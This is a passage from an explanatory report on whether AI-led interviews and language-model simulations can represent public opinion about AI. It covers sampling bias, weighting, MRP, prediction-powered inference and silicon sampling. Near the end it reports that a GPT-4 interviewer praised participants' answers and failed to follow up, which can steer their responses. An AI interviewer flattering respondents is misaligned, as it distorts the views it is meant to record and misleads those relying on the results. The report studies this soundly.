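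Hitzig and colleagues also tested whether the criteria worked for people who hadn't written them. For 140 of the prompts, 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries ranked new answers. Both groups preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It is mildly reassuring that the criteria predicted the newcomers' choices about as well as those of the original participants, but the newcomers had also volunteered for a study of chatbot answers. The researchers say their sample can't support strong claims about how people in general would respond, and they present the dataset as a research tool rather than a standard that models should meet.

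### A sample of the world every two months

For its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project surveys about 1,000 people from around 70 countries every two months, collecting their answers to questions about AI and their reasons. It recruits them through Prolific, the research marketplace that also supplied the participants for PRISM. The project describes one set of participants as a stratified representative sample, which means that the organisers divide the population into groups and recruit people from each. But they can recruit only people who have joined Prolific, so any agreement between PRISM and the Global Dialogues may partly reflect the kind of person who signs up there.

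The published totals for the Global Dialogues don't match. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds and more than 6,000 people, while the organization's review of the same year, *Democracy and AI*, reports six dialogues and over 10,000 participants. Hadfield (2026) analyses seven rounds with 7,500 participants. Repeat participation could explain the difference between 7,500 participants and about 6,000 people, but six rounds of 1,000 would total 6,000, not 10,000.

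Hadfield also measured how closely the participants match the world's population. His index is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is the share of a sample that would have to move to a different category for the mix to match the population. A perfect match scores 1. In the two-group consultation, 60% of the participants would have to be replaced by people from the other group, so the score is 0.4. The Global Dialogues scored between 0.33 and 0.36 on detailed demographic categories. A sample of that size can't score 1 because it has too few people to fill every small category in the right proportion, and these scores are about 43% of the maximum it could reach. By the group formula, the score alone isn't enough to work out how wrong the answers are.

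One result suggests that the participants use AI much more than most people do. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 67% of them use AI for emotional support at least once a month. In Gallup's later survey, cited by Cave, 57% of people in the median country had never tried AI for any purpose. Even in the United States, only 68% had ever tried it. The two projects cover different countries, and the median country's figure may differ from the share of all people, but a sample that represented the whole world would be very unlikely to produce that 67%.

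The wording of a survey question also matters. The 2025 index reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. In the annual review, 58% agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local representatives. If both describe the same answers, one description is wrong, because people might expect an AI to make better decisions without trusting it. In either case, they might not want it to decide for them.

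The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results to test their assumptions and choose what to evaluate in AI systems. Its platform, Weval, turns public priorities into tests of models. For 2026, the organisation planned to expand to more places in the Global South and to follow the same people over time, which would show whether individuals change their minds.

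### What a sample of users gets wrong

For the first Anthropic Public Record, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, the same months as its interviews. The polling company YouGov recruited them from its online panel. Many of them don't use AI, so the survey allows a direct comparison between AI users and everyone else.

| Question | Heavy AI users | People who don't use AI | Everyone |
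|---|---|---|---|
| Worried that AI will cause job losses | 54% | 70% | 64% |
| Worried that people will become unable to think for themselves | 46% | 62% | 56% |
| Want the government involved in AI | 74% | Not given | 71% |

In the first two rows, the heavy users are people who use AI at work every day. In the third, they are the roughly 6% of Americans who use it every day both at work and in private life. Consulting only these users would understate public worry about job losses by 10 points, though it would still find that most people are worried. On the loss of independent thinking, it would show the opposite majority. On government involvement, users and the public differ by only 3 points, so consulting only users would make little difference.

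The formula for effective sample size converts these errors into an equivalent number of random interviews. No matter how many daily users an AI interviewed, it would estimate the public's worry over job losses about as accurately as if it had interviewed 23 randomly chosen Americans. For views on government involvement, interviewing the heaviest users would be about as accurate as interviewing 230 randomly chosen Americans.

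The heaviest users also differed from the public on one policy question, the pace of AI development. Anthropic found that they were markedly less likely than other Americans to say it should slow down or stop, and that they trusted AI companies more. An AI company that asked only its heaviest users whether to slow down would therefore be more likely to get the answer that suits its business. But on how heavily the government should regulate particular areas, such as privacy and child safety, the heaviest users again agreed closely with the public.

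Weighting the users to match the census wouldn't necessarily help. The heaviest users are more often college-educated than other Americans, so an organiser might give graduates less weight. But people with postgraduate degrees were almost 10 points more worried about job losses than people with no more than a high school education. If the same pattern holds among users, giving graduates less weight would lower the measured worry further and increase the error.

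Which users take part also matters. In Gallup's American results, as Cave reports them, 68% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never tried it. Since 23% of Americans used AI daily and 32% never had, these figures imply that about 75% of all Americans were worried, and 76% of all users. A random sample of users would have come within about a point of the national figure, while a sample of daily users would have been 7 points too low. An invitation that appears inside a chatbot for one week is much more likely to reach daily users than less frequent ones.

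### The survey behind the comparison

The Public Record has its own selection problem. Anthropic gives a national margin of error of ±0.6 points, which covers only sampling error. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of about ±0.4 points. The difference probably comes from weighting. YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people in most states regardless of population, so people in small states had a much better chance of taking part, and their answers have to count for less in the national total.

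The weights match the sample to American residents aged 16 and over on state, age, gender, education, race and ethnicity. But everyone in the sample was an internet user who had joined a survey panel. YouGov also ran the election survey in which Meng found that Trump's voters were under-represented. If panel members use AI more than other people of the same age and education, the true level of worry about job losses may be above 64%. The estimated gap between AI users and non-users could also be wrong, since people who avoid AI but answer online surveys may differ from people who avoid both.

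The results of Anthropic's two projects probably differed more because of the questions than because of the choice of participants. In the interviews, 25% of North Americans raised jobs and the economy as a concern. In the survey, 54% of Americans who used AI daily at work were worried about job losses. That 29-point gap is almost three times the 10-point gap between those users and the public. The survey listed 20 possible harms and counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", whereas the interviewees had to come up with their own concerns and named 2.3 on average.

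As in the PRISM survey, people may have cared about things they didn't mention. This is a practical problem because Anthropic later used Claude to infer people's occupations and their fear of losing their own jobs from what they happened to mention in the interviews.

The hopes people reported also depended on the question. Curing diseases came first in the survey, where 48% put it among their top three hopes. In the interviews, only 9% mainly hoped for AI to solve society's problems, a category that includes disease. But the interviewer had asked what AI would do "for you", so someone who mentioned wanting help with their email may still want a cure for cancer more.

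### Why ask users at all?

Anthropic says it interviews its users to learn things it can't find out any other way. Its earlier research showed what people used Claude for, but much less about how Claude affected their lives or what role they wanted it to have. An AI interviewer can ask tens of thousands of people about this in their own languages.

Users can report what they have experienced with AI, while someone who has never used it would have to guess. Among interviewees who worried that relying on AI weakens people's thinking, 46% had seen it happen, and educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average participant to have seen it. Users are also a sensible group to consult about many product decisions, such as how long Claude's answers should be or how it should respond to someone who is grieving. But a sample of users is a poor one for decisions that affect people who don't use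 the product.

Anthropic suggests that the heaviest users might also show what everyone will think once AI is more widespread. That could be true if using AI reassures people. But optimistic people may simply start using AI first, in which case their views tell us little about the people who start later. Anthropic thinks this probably explains at least some of the difference, since nearly two-thirds of the heaviest users describe themselves as early adopters of technology. Reassurance alone also doesn't easily explain Gallup's figures, in which Americans who had tried AI but didn't use it daily were more worried than those who had never tried it. Perhaps the people it worried stopped using it so often. Following the same people over several years would help to separate these explanations.

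### People whom none of these consultations reach

The largest missing group is people without internet access. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, or about 27% of humanity. Nearly all of them live in low- and middle-income countries.

That is enough to leave the result of even a perfect online consultation in doubt. Suppose an AI interviewed everyone with internet access, they all answered honestly, and 60% of them favoured a policy. Support across humanity would be 44% if nobody offline agreed and 71% if everyone offline did. Support online would have to exceed 68% to guarantee a majority of humanity whatever people offline thought. The extremes are unlikely, but the interviews alone can't rule them out.

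The consultations also missed children. The minimum age was 16 in the Public Record, and Claude.ai and Prolific require people to be at least 18. Today's children will probably live with AI for longer than anyone who took part. Because the consultations relied on written questions, they also excluded adults who can't read. UNESCO, the UN's education agency, counts more than 700 million of them. Many are presumably offline as well, so adding them to the number of people who are offline would count many people twice.

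Some people with internet access still had little chance of being heard. The Public Record sought out people who don't use AI, but only in the United States. Elsewhere, such people could take part only if they had joined a research panel, and OpenAI's survey also required them to read English. People who dislike AI too much to discuss it with a chatbot, or who distrust the companies that run these studies, can decline every invitation.

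Most of these adults can be reached. Pew Research Center surveyed more than 41,000 adults in 35 countries in early 2026. In the median middle-income country, 28% had heard nothing about AI, so the survey reached people whom a chatbot company would miss. Cave reports that Gallup, which conducted its 37-country survey with Microsoft, plans to extend its questions on AI to 140. An AI developer could pay for questions in such surveys, or recruit interviewees through them and lend a device to anyone without one.

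Developers can also work through organisations that already have contact with people they would otherwise miss. In India, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with Microsoft Research and Karya, an organisation that pays people across the country to do small digital tasks. Karya's workers helped to write more than 25,000 questions in 11 Indian languages and made over 100,000 assessments of AI answers. The workers aren't a random sample of Indians, and they judged whether the answers were accurate, safe and useful in Indian conditions rather than saying what they wanted from AI in general. But the project included people whom an English-language survey would have excluded.

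Some people who are consulted may not yet have a preference to report. In middle-income countries, a median of 34% told Pew Research Center that they weren't sure how AI would affect the number of jobs, compared with 22% in high-income countries. A person who first hears of AI from the interviewer may have firm views about fairness, family or work, but no opinion yet on how a chatbot should behave. If the questions are only about chatbots, the answers may be opinions that the person formed during the interview.

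## Can the answers of the missing people be estimated?

Researchers can estimate what missing people would have said in an interview, though they can't know for certain. They can give more weight to participants who resemble the missing people. They can fit a statistical model that predicts answers from traits such as age and education. Or they can ask a language model to answer as a missing person would. All three methods assume that missing people would answer like participants who share the traits researchers know about. For a language model, everyone whose writing is in its training data also counts as a participant.

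### Counting some participants for more

Suppose the lopsided consultation in the two-group world has 1,000 participants, 800 from A and 200 from B. Group A makes up 20% of humanity but 80% of the participants, so weighting counts each of its members as 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 of a person. Each member of B counts as 0.8/0.2 = 4 people. The consultation found 560 supporters in A and 80 in B, so weighted support is

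(560 × 0.25 + 80 × 4) / 1,000 = 0.46

That is the true figure, but it is less precise than it looks because four-fifths of the result now depends on 200 people. The usual estimate of the effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² / (800 × 0.25² + 200 × 4²) ≈ 308

The margin of error is therefore about ±5.6 points, compared with ±3.1 for a random sample of 1,000.

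Weighting worked here because the participants from B were typical of B. Now suppose that the members of B whom the AI can reach favour the policy at 55%, while support in B as a whole is still 40%. The weighted result is

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.58

Without weights, the estimate would have been 67%. Weighting brings it closer to the true figure of 46% but leaves it on the wrong side of 50%. Weighting removes the 18 points of error that came from the mix of groups, but it raises the error from B's untypical participants from 3 points to 12, because each of them now counts four times.

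Weighting by a further trait might solve this. Say half of B lives in cities, where 60% favour the policy, and half in villages, where 20% do. The AI reached 175 city dwellers and only 25 villagers, which explains the 55%. If it knows where its participants live and what share of B lives in each place, it can count each villager as 16 people and each of B's city dwellers as about 2.3. Weighted support is then 46% again, but the effective sample size falls to about 136, and the 25 villagers carry 40% of the total weight. The estimate will be off again if those 25 are unusual villagers, and no weighting could make up for having no villagers at all.

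In practice, organisers have to match many traits at once, and they often know only the total for each trait, such as the share of women and the share of graduates. Raking adjusts the weights to match one trait, then the next, and repeats the cycle until they all match. Combinations of traits may still not match, so the weighted sample can have too few female graduates, for example. Poststratification matches every combination, but as *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* points out, this is feasible only for a small number of traits.

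In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) tested how much weighting helps in practice. They used more than 30,000 interviews with Americans who had joined online panels, and compared the results with 24 figures from high-quality government surveys. The unweighted answers were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. No weighting method reduced this below 6 points, so even the best one removed only about 30% of the error.

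The choice of traits mattered much more than the choice of method. Adding political traits, such as party and voter registration, to the basic demographic ones cut the average error by another 1.4 points. More complex methods never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. With raking, increasing the sample from 2,000 interviews to 8,000 shrank the average margin of error from ±1.8 points to ±0.5, but the average error stayed at 6.3 points.

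The political traits helped most on questions about political engagement, where the unweighted error was 22.3 points. Weighting on demographics alone removed only 2.9 of those points, while weighting on both demographics and political traits removed 11.7. To correct a consultation about AI, organisers would probably need to know how much people use AI and how much they trust the companies that make it, and no census records either. SSRS, an American polling company that sells blended samples, says that volunteers for online surveys also differ from other people in their media habits, life satisfaction and altruism.

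### Borrowing from similar people

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) can use far more traits than ordinary poststratification because it doesn't need participants with every combination of them. It divides the population into cells, such as women aged 30 to 44 with a degree who live in Ohio. A regression model then estimates support in each cell by adding an adjustment for each trait to an overall baseline. If no older women took part, the model can still estimate their support from the answers of older men and younger women.

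The word "multilevel" refers to how the model treats groups with few participants. Suppose it expects 50% support in some state, and four of the five participants from that state say yes. Their answers alone would suggest 80%. If states typically differ from the model's expectation by about 10 points, a simplified version of the calculation counts that expectation as 25 extra participants (0.25, the variance of one answer, divided by 0.01, the variance between states):

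(4 + 25 × 0.5) / (5 + 25) = 0.55

If 400 out of 500 people had said yes, the estimate would be 79%, because that many answers would be enough evidence that the state really is different.

The last step is poststratification. The AI multiplies each cell's estimated support by the number of people in that cell, adds up the results and divides by the total population. This step needs no participants, but someone must know how many people are in every cell.

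The best-known success of MRP is a poll of Xbox users about how they would vote in the 2012 US presidential election, reported in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015). Over 45 days, 345,858 people gave 750,148 interviews. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but he lost the election.

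Wang and colleagues divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and their vote in 2008, which produced 176,256 cells with about two participants per cell on average. They took the size of each cell from exit polls of 101,638 voters in the 2008 election. On the day before the 2012 election, their adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's support was 0.6 points from the actual result. The typical error for states was 1.8 points. The Xbox sample had very few women aged 65 and over, but the estimate of their support for Obama was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

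Much of this success probably came from knowing people's party and previous vote. Two people who share a party, an ideology and a voting history usually vote the same way next time, whether or not they play video games. No comparable facts are known to predict how cautious someone thinks a chatbot should be, and no one has counted how many people worldwide fall into each combination of age, education, religion and attitude to technology.

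MRP also doesn't always do better than simpler methods. In Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls*, MRP and raking did equally well at estimating four national figures. MRP did much better for Hispanic Americans, removing 12 more points of error than raking from the estimate of how many had voted in 2012. Registered voters were overrepresented in the unweighted sample by 17 points overall but by 36 points among Hispanics, and raking had corrected only the overall share. For white people and people with a high school education or less, raking was more accurate. MRP also requires a separate model for every question, so an AI applying it to thousands of questions would need thousands of models.

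The British general election of 2024 shows how MRP can fail. In *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem*, Hanretty (2024) reviews the model he built for the polling company Survation. It predicted that the Conservatives would win fewer than 100 seats, but they won more. It also put the probability of Labour winning fewer than 418 seats close to zero, but Labour won fewer. In *Where did the polls go wrong?*, Rosenbaum notes that all the MRP forecasts erred in Labour's favour, which suggests a shared cause rather than bad luck. Pollsters blamed late changes of mind, turnout, Conservatives who hid their views, and problems with how the polls accounted for age and religion, and better weights would fix only some of these.

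Not all the pollsters regarded the election as a failure. YouGov says its own MRP model correctly predicted the winner in 92% of constituencies. Both accounts can be true, because a party can do several points worse than a model predicts and still win most of the seats where it was ahead.

An election result shows how far off a forecast was, but researchers estimating public opinion may have no such check. The political scientists Matt Buttice and Ben Highton report that the accuracy of MRP varies a lot when it is used to estimate opinion in American states from national surveys of about 1,500 people. With a single survey, they say, researchers have little idea how good the estimates are unless they already know the true figures. Their summary was published by Gelman (2013), one of the statisticians behind the Xbox study.

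### Correcting a large sample with a small one

Suppose an AI company has millions of answers from its users and can also afford to interview 400 people chosen at random. It can use the large sample to predict how everyone would answer, and the small one to measure how far those predictions are from the truth:

corrected estimate = average prediction for the population + average of (answer − prediction) in the random sample

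In the two-group world, the large sample leads the company to predict 70% support in A and 55% in B, for an average of 58%. The random sample's average answer matches the prediction in A but is 15 points lower in B, where support is really 40%. B makes up 80% of the random sample, so the average correction is −12 points and the corrected estimate is 46%.

The general name for this is prediction-powered inference. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) traces it back to older methods in survey statistics. The paper shows that the corrected estimate is right on average even if the predictions are badly biased, because the second term subtracts any bias that the first term adds.

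The 400 random answers would also have been right on average without the predictions, so the predictions only reduce the margin of error. How much they reduce it depends on how well they explain differences between individuals. If they explain a share R² of the variation in people's answers, n random interviews are as precise as about n/(1 − R²) interviews without predictions. An R² of 0.1 is equivalent to interviewing 11% more people, and it takes an R² of 0.5 to match doubling the sample.

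In the two-group world, a person's group is a weak predictor of their answer, because both groups contain many people on each side. With the company's predictions, the 400 random interviews are as informative as about 418 interviews without them, so the millions of answers from users have added the equivalent of about 18 interviews.

The company could instead ask the 400 people in the random sample how much they use AI and how much they trust it, and then weight its users to match. This would let it adjust the users' answers to thousands of questions that the random sample never answered. But it would have to assume again that users and non-users with the same traits think alike, which correcting each question separately doesn't require.

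False answers about traits can also distort the adjustment. In a presentation on combining random and volunteer samples, Pew Research Center warned that a sizeable share of the participants in some subgroups may not belong to them. Adding volunteers may reduce the total error for some subgroups and increase it for others.

### Asking a model to play the missing people

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a particular person or kind of person would. Lisa Argyle and colleagues made the early case for using them in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They gave GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, first-person descriptions that included details such as race and sex, and had it answer as each person described. They called this "silicon sampling". They argued that GPT-3 had learned many different biases rather than one, so the right description could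 bring out a particular group's attitudes. Its answers reproduced many of the real patterns in the American surveys they examined.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave the model far more information about each person. An AI held voice interviews of about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, covering their life stories and views on society. The participants also answered survey questions, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the questions and games, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

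According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), simulations based on these interviews matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched themselves. A later revision of the research, which used Claude Opus 5.5, shows how much of that comes from knowing the person:

| How the answers were predicted | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
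| Claude, given the person's demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always choosing the most common answer is 75% as accurate as the participants' own repeat answers. Using the interview raises this to 87%. The interview may not need to last a full two hours, because removing a random 80% of its text still gave 67.1% accuracy, which kept about three-quarters of the full interview's gain over demographic traits.

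This can help an AI predict how its participants would answer questions it never asked them. It is much less useful for estimating what missing people think, because the AI has no interviews with them. It usually knows only their demographic traits, and Claude's predictions from those were barely better than giving everyone the same answer. The simulated participants would also have the same selection bias as the real ones.

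### How a good guess about each person can give a bad total

Suppose a simulation in the two-group world gives each person the most likely answer for their group, so everyone in A says yes and everyone in B says no. The simulation predicts 62% of individuals correctly, but it estimates support for the policy at 20% instead of 46% because it removes the variation within each group.

Language models have a milder version of this problem. In the work of Park and colleagues, answers simulated from demographic traits had only 70% of the standard deviation of the real answers. Adding the interviews and survey answers raised this to 87%. The simulated people's attitudes also followed their political ideology too closely. The average correlation between the two was 0.26 among the real participants, but 0.57 in the simulations based on demographic traits and 0.38 in the richer simulations. An AI relying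 on such simulations would overestimate how divided people are into political camps and miss people with unusual combinations of views.

Average answers also had errors, and using the interviews and survey answers together roughly halved them. This information didn't help with the economic games, where the simulations were no more accurate than predicting that everyone would make the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that what people say about their values may not show how they act when money is at stake.

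Part of the loss of variety comes from asking a model for one answer at a time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model that should have answered A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time answered A in all 200 attempts. When the researchers instead asked it to describe the whole distribution, it answered 70% and 30%. So it may be better to ask a model what share of a group would say yes than to have it play each member, but only if its estimate of that share is accurate.

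### Countries and groups that models know less about

The people missing from a consultation are often missing from training data as well. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine openly available models on 160 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs. They compared simulated and real answers for groups in 59 countries. The simulations tended to be more accurate for countries with higher incomes and more internet use. They did well for Australia, North America and Europe, and badly for Egypt, Jordan and Iraq.

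Some of the errors were large. More than 95% of Iraqis said they trusted their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans, but one model predicted about 40% for both countries. On most questions, its answers for Iraq were closer to real Americans' answers than to real Iraqis'. The researchers asked another model to choose between freedom and security on behalf of Jordanians. 90% of Jordanians choose security, but the model put all of its probability on freedom when asked in English, and 79% on security when asked in Arabic.

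Asking in the local language usually helped, though for some models it mainly moved the advantage from one group of countries to another. Giving the model a group's real answers to three related questions helped more reliably. In the most accurate model overall, this roughly halved the inequality between countries. But it requires that someone has already surveyed the group, so it works best for groups missing from one consultation rather than all of them.

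The nine models are older than today's leading ones, and most are much smaller. Newer models may have narrowed these gaps, but they haven't closed them. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a national population that researchers had rarely studied. The simulated answers differed meaningfully from real ones with both methods used to produce them.

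Naming a country makes simulated answers more accurate, but not accurate enough. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on the European Social Survey in which adding the country's name raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. A correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) finds that naming a country moves the simulated answers toward those of its people, but not far enough, and that the simulated answers vary much less than real ones.

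*Population Fidelity* (2026) describes research in which the groups that models misrepresented varied arbitrarily between models and topics. This makes these errors harder to correct, because a correction that works for one model on religion may fail for another model, or for the same model on immigration.

Researchers check the simulations against surveys that may also miss some of the people they most need to know about. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) covers 64 countries and finds larger errors in poor regions with little internet access. Its data probably underrepresent linguistic minorities and people who are offline, so researchers may lack the answers they would need to detect a simulation's errors about these groups.

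A similar problem can arise even when the AI has talked to someone. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) reports on a study in which language models sorted interview responses into categories. The models' errors were related to the interviewee's refugee status, gender and education. If an AI interviewer misunderstood refugees more often than it misunderstood others, it would distort refugees' views even after speaking to the right number of them.

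### Questions the model has not seen

A model might do well on a famous survey because it saw the results in training, but the interview proposal depends on it doing well on new questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a small specialised model with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which received a few example answers in the prompt. The measure is total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no question is the error in percentage points. On new questions, the specialised model was off by 4.7 points on average, Opus 5 by 3.7 and Opus 5.5 by 3.3.

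These errors are small, comparable to the margin of error of a random sample of a thousand people. But they are for Europeans, whom researchers survey often and who write a great deal online. On another set of questions, which the specialised model hadn't been trained on but which came from survey families it had seen, its error was 4.5 points, compared with 5.1 for an ordinary statistical model and 5.6 for using the national figure. So simulation helps here, but a real national survey would already provide most of the accuracy.

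*Synthetic social data* (2025) argues that even small, unrepresentative samples of real people have often been more accurate than language models. The results for Europe suggest that this is no longer true everywhere, but it may well still be true for the populations least covered in the models' training data.

### What simulated answers can safely add

An AI can generate any number of simulated answers, which makes the usual margin of error meaningless. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes a way to calculate a more realistic one. Researchers take similar questions that real people have already answered and find how many simulated answers to use so that the margins of error include the real figure as often as they should. They then use that number of simulated answers for the new question. The number is lower when the simulated answers differ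 more from real people's.

If simulated averages are typically wrong by 5 points, the earlier formula for effective sample size implies that the simulation is worth roughly 100 random interviews, however many answers it produces. The method's guarantee also depends on the new question being like the old ones. Good results on questions about the economy in Canada would be weak evidence that the method works for a question about religion in Iraq.

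Prediction-powered inference offers a stronger guarantee because it checks the simulation against real answers to the same question. The calculation is the same as before, with the language model supplying the predictions. The simulation that had everyone in A saying yes and everyone in B saying no gives an average of 20%. In a random sample, the real answers would average 26 points higher than the predictions, so the corrected estimate would be 46%.

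The estimate is guaranteed to be right on average, but the simulation won't necessarily make it more precise. Here the predictions are so crude that their errors vary more than the real answers do. With the simulation, 400 random interviews would give an estimate only as precise as about 318 would give without it.

Wei and Zhu measured how much precision better predictions add, using 83 questions from two American surveys, one about opinions and the other about health, and a separate file with the demographic traits of more than three million people. For average opinions, statistical models trained on other people's survey answers added as much precision as surveying 6.5% to 7.5% more people. The best language model added as much as surveying 2.8% more, or about 100 extra people in a survey of 3,544. For health, the gain was equivalent to surveying 12.2% more people with the best statistical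 model and 2.6% more with the best language model.

The language models used, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, weren't the strongest available, and they were given only people's demographic traits. A model given someone's interview would predict better. But to use those predictions for a whole population, an AI would need interviews with nearly everyone, or at least with a much larger, representative sample.

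Language models are more useful when a question is so new that there are no earlier answers to train on. GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people would rate their own health had a correlation of 0.44 with their real answers. A statistical model needed about a thousand people's answers to the same question to do as well. An AI that has to ask about thousands of new issues would often have no earlier answers, and could use simulated ones to decide which questions most need real interviews.

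Any question that matters would still require a random sample of real people, and most people invited to join one decline. Wei and Zhu warn that their method doesn't correct for people who refuse or are missing from the sampling frame. Suppose the company in the two-group world sends out random invitations, and the members of B who accept are the same kind of people it could already reach, of whom 55% are in favour. Even if it gets the right number of people from each group, their answers will match its predictions, so the average correction will be zero and the estimate will stay at 58%.

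## Does talking with an AI record preferences or change them?

A perfectly chosen sample can still give wrong answers. Many people have no view on a question until somebody asks them, and the view they then produce depends partly on the wording.

Suppose 30 of every 100 people in the two-group world have never thought about the policy and make up an answer on the spot. Of the other 70, 31 support it. If the 30 split evenly, 15 more people say they support the policy, and the total is 46%, as before. If a more favorable wording led 21 of the 30 to say yes, the total would be 52%. If a less favorable one led only nine to say yes, it would be 40%. We couldn't tell from the answers which figure to believe.

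### Opinions made on the spot

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their later answers on several issues were only weakly related to their earlier ones. Many of them apparently had no opinion to report. Later researchers found other signs that people form their preferences as they answer. Someone may choose A over B but then rate B higher, and people respond differently to a "90% survival rate" than to a "10% mortality rate". The political scientist John Zaller argued that people hold a mix of considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Earlier questions can bring some of these to mind, so Anthropic's interviewer may have affected people's answers by asking about hopes before worries.

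Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Position* and argue that it also applies to the ratings that developers use to train language models. They examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone rated an identical exchange more than once and gave scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that 25 of these involved content that gave nobody a basis for a preference. For example, one participant gave the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. Another 14 involved a real conflict between standards, such as whether a neutral answer about a celebrity was balanced or evasive.

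The researchers selected those cases because the scores disagreed, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. They estimate that it affects 20% to 55% of comparable pairs of ratings in PRISM, depending on which pairs they count. Wording had a similar effect in another dataset, where people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. When two requests meant the same thing, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

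Other people answer consistently but interpret the question differently than intended. One person takes "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeating the question can't reveal this, because both will give the same answers. An interviewer can ask what they mean, which is one of the best arguments for using a conversation instead of a questionnaire.

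### What happens if the inconsistent people are removed?

The harm ratings come from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of judgements by Americans. Ghafouri and colleagues measured each rater's inconsistency by dividing the spread of their ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the spread of their ratings on requests picked at random from all those they had rated. They report that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

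Their abstract also says that the filtering moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. The body of the paper gives 13.2 points as the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the two halves are equal in size, the group formula gives a smaller effect for removing one of them:

(1 − 0.5) × 13.2 = 6.6 points

The reversals may need a similar correction. In a simulation with panels of five, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent raters served, and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones did. These add up to 28 of the dataset's 150 requests, or nearly 19%, so the headline figure may combine both sets of changes. If so, filtering out the less consistent raters would account for changed verdicts on about 11% of requests.

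Even the smaller figures matter, because filtering out inconsistent raters changes who is in the sample. The consistent raters were stricter, so filtering removes mostly lenient people. Demographic traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so comparing the remaining raters with the census wouldn't reveal this selection bias.

Whether the filtered result is more accurate depends on why the inconsistent raters were lenient. Some may have been guessing, and guesses on a 100-point scale average about 50, which pulls down the scores of very harmful requests. But the measure may also penalise careful judgement. A rater who distinguishes between asking about warning signs and asking about methods may count as less consistent than one who gives every request about self-harm a score near 90.

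It seems safer to find out which questions people have no settled view on than to discard those people. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5–8% of the items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. Repeating 5% of a 10,000-rating task at 50 cents per rating would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. If an AI learned this way that people had no stable opinion on a policy, it could report that instead of a percentage.

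People's circumstances may also shift their answers in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions could change many raters' preferences at the same time, but they have not yet tested this. Averaging the raters' answers would not remove such an effect.

### One interviewer for everyone

Human interviewers influence answers too, through their tone and the follow-up questions they choose. A large survey uses many interviewers, so their influences partly cancel out, but an AI consultation may use a single model for every conversation.

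Suppose differences between interviewers account for 1% of the variation in people's answers. If 1,000 interviewers each talk to 80 people, their 80,000 interviews are worth about 45,000 independent ones, according to the formula for repeated judgements. If one interviewer talks to all 80,000 people, the interviews are worth about 100. Any slant that interviewer has will remain in the result, however many more people it talks to.

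Researchers have begun to compare AI interviewers with human ones. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2024) had students discuss politics and democracy in six interviews led by fellow students and five led by GPT-4. Two assistants checked everything the interviewers said against a set of guidelines and counted an average of 72 breaches in each AI interview and 64 in each human one.

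The AI and the students tended to make different mistakes. The AI was responsible for 88% of the failures to follow up on a surprising or unclear answer, and for two-thirds of the cases in which an interviewer judged an answer, usually by praising it. For example, it told one participant that their definition of politics was "quite insightful". The students were responsible for 75% of the cases in which an interviewer suggested possible answers. Praise and suggestions can both steer people, because praise shows which answers the interviewer likes and suggestions supply answers that people might not have thought of.

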